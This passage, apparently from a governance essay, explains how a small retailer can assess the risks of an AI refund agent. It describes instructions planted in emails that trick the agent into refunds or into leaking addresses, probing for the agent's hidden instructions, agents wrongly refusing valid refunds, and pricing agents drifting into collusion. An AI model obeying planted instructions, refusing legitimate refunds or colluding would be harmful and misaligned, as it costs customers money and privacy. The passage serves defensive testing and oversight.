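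Developers could learn more about deployments by reading more of their customers' data, but this would compromise the privacy of the people in it. Goemans and colleagues discuss automated monitoring that keeps a customer's logs only when a precise filter detects signs of serious misuse, such as work on a pathogen. They doubt that this would be legally and commercially viable at the necessary scale. They find it most promising when a provider combines several signals, such as suspicious content and an unusual jump in computing use.

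A hypothetical example illustrates the benefits and drawbacks of combining signals. Suppose a provider handles 100 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000.

| Reviewers read a request if | Harmless requests read | Dangerous requests read |
|---|---|---|
| The filter flags it | About 100,000 | 90 |
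| The filter flags it and computing use is unusual | About 1,000 | 45 |

The second row assumes that computing use is unusual for 1% of the harmless flagged requests and half of the dangerous ones. Reviewers then intrude on a hundredth as many innocent customers but miss half of the dangerous requests they would otherwise have read. That tradeoff may be justified for catching someone working on a pathogen. It would be hard to justify for refunds, because a developer that read every email to the retailer would see thousands of home addresses without learning which parcels had been returned.

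#### Secret test results

Deployers, conversely, need information that developers hold. CoSAI's list of the minimum evidence a buyer should get from a model's developer includes the results of simulated attacks, a model card, documents on the training data and tests for bias. Goemans and colleagues want developers to explain the purpose and limits of their evaluations to the companies that build on their models.

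A developer has good reason to withhold the attacks, since anyone who obtained them could try them on all of the developer's customers. The retailer can assess its risk without them, but it needs to know how often attacks succeeded, how many attempts the attacker had, how the hostile text reached the model and which safeguards were on. Those facts would do little to help an attacker, so secrecy is a weak reason for leaving them out.

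If the retailer wanted more, the developer could run its secret attacks against a test copy of the refund agent and return only the score. This would require the retailer to reveal how its agent works and the developer to do some work for a small customer. A trade association could arrange this for many retailers at once.

### Who can reduce the risk most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could avoid it most cheaply. For an AI agent, that party can differ between risks, and even between two consequences of the same attack.

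Suppose a developer with 10,000 business customers could halve the success rate of planted instructions for $2 million, or $200 per customer. The retailer could instead spend $100 of an employee's time lowering its refund limit from $5,000 to $50, which would cut the largest single loss by 99%. The lower limit is better value for protecting refunds, but it would not stop a planted instruction from extracting a customer's address. Improving the model would make both less likely.

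Writing good attacks takes scarce expertise, but running them takes few resources, as Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment showed. If a specialist needs three weeks to write a set of tests for shop agents, 1,000 retailers that each commissioned their own would pay for 3,000 weeks of work. They could instead share one set and each spend an afternoon running it. Most small firms could therefore run tests that someone else had written, even if they can't write their own.

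Shared lists of assumptions would also save work. Ziosi and colleagues describe the "use-case profiles" of the US standards body NIST, which adapt its general risk framework to a sector such as finance or healthcare. A profile for online shops could list the usual tools, customers and frauds, and each retailer would then add whatever was unusual about its business. Public tests lose value over time, because attackers can study them and developers can train models on them, so their maintainers would have to keep adding new attacks.

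### Who will do it if nobody volunteers?

A regulator can supervise each of the few frontier developers, but it can't inspect every shop and clinic that uses a model. This is a practical reason to give developers as many duties as they can sensibly carry. However, the laws on frontier models mostly concern catastrophic harm and would not require anyone to test an agent that handles refunds.

The two frameworks can't compel anyone either. IMDA's framework is guidance, and CoSAI's leaves the consequences of failure to regulation, contracts and company policy. Contracts help only buyers that can negotiate them. Large customers can demand evidence from a developer, and small ones benefit if the developer then publishes it.

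Software can enforce some duties at little cost. A company that sells access to a model or an agent platform could refuse to switch on a payment tool until the customer had entered a spending limit and named a person who can stop the agent. This would reach thousands of small firms that no inspector will visit. It couldn't ensure that the limit was sensible or that the named person was paying attention, and a supplier might resist anything that makes its sign-up slower than a competitor's.

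Suppliers and software defaults will do little about mistakes that benefit the deployer. If a shop's agent refuses valid refunds, the developer has little reason to look for those mistakes, and the shop gains by ignoring them. Someone without a stake in the result, such as an auditor or a consumer regulator, has to read a sample of refusals.

### The refund agent's assessment

The retailer can put all of this in one table. Each row lists a risk, the evidence the retailer inherits from the developer, the assumption that must hold for the agent to be acceptably safe, and the person or company that checks that assumption.

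| Risk | Developer's evidence | Assumption of use | Who checks it | What triggers a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model helps someone make a weapon | Tests of capabilities and safeguards, some by outside groups | The agent runs on the developer's service with the standard safeguards on | The developer tests the safeguards; the retailer confirms that its account has no exemption | Fine-tuning, a move to an open model, or new documents about hazardous products |
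| A planted instruction obtains a refund | Success rates for injections in the developer's own set-ups | Emails reach the model as tool results, and the refund tool rejects anything above $50 | The retailer sends hostile emails to a test copy | A new model version, tool or system prompt |
| A dishonest customer obtains a refund | None | The agent sees the warehouse's record of the parcel before it pays | The retailer compares refunds with returned parcels | A new warehouse or courier system, or a higher refund limit |
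| The agent reveals another customer's address | Injection rates, which cover only attacks | The order tool returns only the sender's own orders | An employee writes in as one customer and asks about another | A new data source, or memory that lasts between conversations |
| The agent refuses a valid refund | General accuracy tests | The agent has the current returns policy and the law of the customer's country | Someone outside the refunds team reads a sample of refusals | A new policy, country or model version |
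| A customer misunderstands the reply | None for these customers | The reply gives the decision, the reason and any deadline in plain words | The retailer asks a few dozen customers what they understood | A new language or user group |
| A customer in distress gets no help | Tests of sensitive conversations, including with teenagers | The agent passes the email on, and someone is on duty to read it | The retailer sends test emails at night and at weekends | A new user group or model version, or a change in staff hours |
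| The agent wrongly says a product is not under recall | None | The agent asks for the product number and checks a current recall list | The retailer tries numbers that are on the list and numbers that are not | A new product range or supplier |
| The agent deletes records | Tests of destructive and unauthorised actions | The agent's credentials can't delete anything | An employee tries to delete a test record with them | A new tool, new credentials or more autonomy |

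The developer provides no relevant evidence on three of the nine risks, so a retailer that relied only on the system card would leave them out. For the weapons risk, the retailer only has to confirm how its account is set up, which takes a few minutes.

An assumption belongs in the table only if someone can check whether it is true. For example, an employee can check "The order tool returns only the sender's own orders" by asking for someone else's order, but no one can check "The agent handles personal data responsibly."

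### When to assess again

IMDA advises companies to decide in advance which events start a new review. It lists four kinds:

- technical changes, such as a new model version or a modified tool
- changes in the business or its surroundings
- signs of trouble, such as odd behaviour or falling performance
- new legal requirements

It also suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as refining the prompt. This advice is risky for agents. Cartagena and Teixeira found that a few sentences in the system prompt could greatly change how often a model made forbidden tool calls. The retailer should treat a new prompt like a new tool and repeat the tests whose results the prompt could change.

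Adding a second agent is another reason to retest, even if each agent works well alone. IMDA describes a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and a revenue protection agent that blocks refunds above a threshold. The first could promise a customer a refund that the second then blocks.

When something changes, the retailer has to review only the rows that list it in the table's last column, which keeps the work manageable. If the model changes four times a year, the prompt twelve times and the data sources twice, the retailer does 18 reviews a year. At two hours each, that is 36 hours.

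Some changes are easy to miss because nobody announces them. A supplier may update a finished product without telling the retailer, so the retailer should ask for notice in its contract or choose a fixed version of the model where the developer offers one. The manager who raised the refund limit before Christmas may have told nobody, but a regular check of the settings would catch the change. CoSAI recommends reviewing the classification of the more autonomous agents every quarter.

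### What can a small firm do?

A shop with 40 employees could not follow CoSAI's full plan, which takes about 16 months and includes a committee with an executive sponsor and a leader for each of the five layers. It could still do a few things that cover most of the table:

- Set the refund limit, a daily cap and the restriction on order records in software before the agent handles any real emails.
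- Start small. Singapore's government technology agency first gave coding agents only to its own staff, on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. The retailer could begin with drafts that staff send, then allow refunds up to $20.
- Keep a fixed set of test emails, including hostile ones, and run it after every change.
- Each week, read 20 refusals and compare the week's refunds with the warehouse's records.
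- Name one person who can switch the agent off, and have that person practise doing it.

The retailer can borrow a method for the test emails from another of IMDA's case studies. The consultancy Knovel tested whether an agent at the property company City Developments Limited showed employees only the data they were allowed to see. Knovel logged in with restricted accounts, asked increasingly indirect questions about forbidden subjects, and compared the answers with those that authorised staff received. It also gave the agent partly correct versions of the agent's hidden instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest.

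Small samples can reveal common problems but not rare ones. If 5% of refusals are wrong, a reader who checks 20 a week has a 64% chance of finding at least one wrong refusal in the first week and a 98% chance within four weeks. If the retailer runs 20 hostile emails 15 times each and none succeeds, it can be fairly confident that those emails work less than 1% of the time. An attacker who words the request differently might still succeed, so the retailer needs the refund limit even after a perfect result.

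### Risks that nobody can assess alone

Even if every deployer completed such a table, they could all miss the same danger. Goemans and colleagues call it a "monoculture" when one or a few models become so common that a subtle flaw in them spreads everywhere. They also warn of cascading failures, in which agents in connected systems such as financial markets set off one another's mistakes.

Suppose 1,000 shops each have a 1% chance of a serious agent failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten shops fail in a typical year, and a year with more than 30 failures would be extremely rare. If all the shops use one model and the failures come from a flaw in it, then no shop fails in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 fail in the remaining year. Each shop's risk is 1% in both cases, so no shop could tell from its own tests whether failures would be independent or shared.

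The developer knows how many customers use the model, but it may not know how many of them could cope without it. A regulator could ask the customers, but would need the developer's list of them. An assessment of this risk therefore needs information from the developer, the regulator and the customers. Attackers make the problem worse, because someone who finds an email that fools one shop's agent can send it to every shop that uses the same model. Shops could limit the damage by sharing such emails quickly, after removing their customers' details.

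Agents at different companies can also affect one another. IMDA gives the example of pricing agents that watch one another's prices and settle on higher ones without any instruction to collude. Each company could test its own agent and find nothing wrong.

The retailer can prepare for a shared model to fail, even though it can't estimate the chance of that happening. IMDA warns that staff who leave routine work to agents may forget how to do it themselves, so the retailer could have staff handle all refunds by hand for one day every quarter, and time how long the queue takes to clear.
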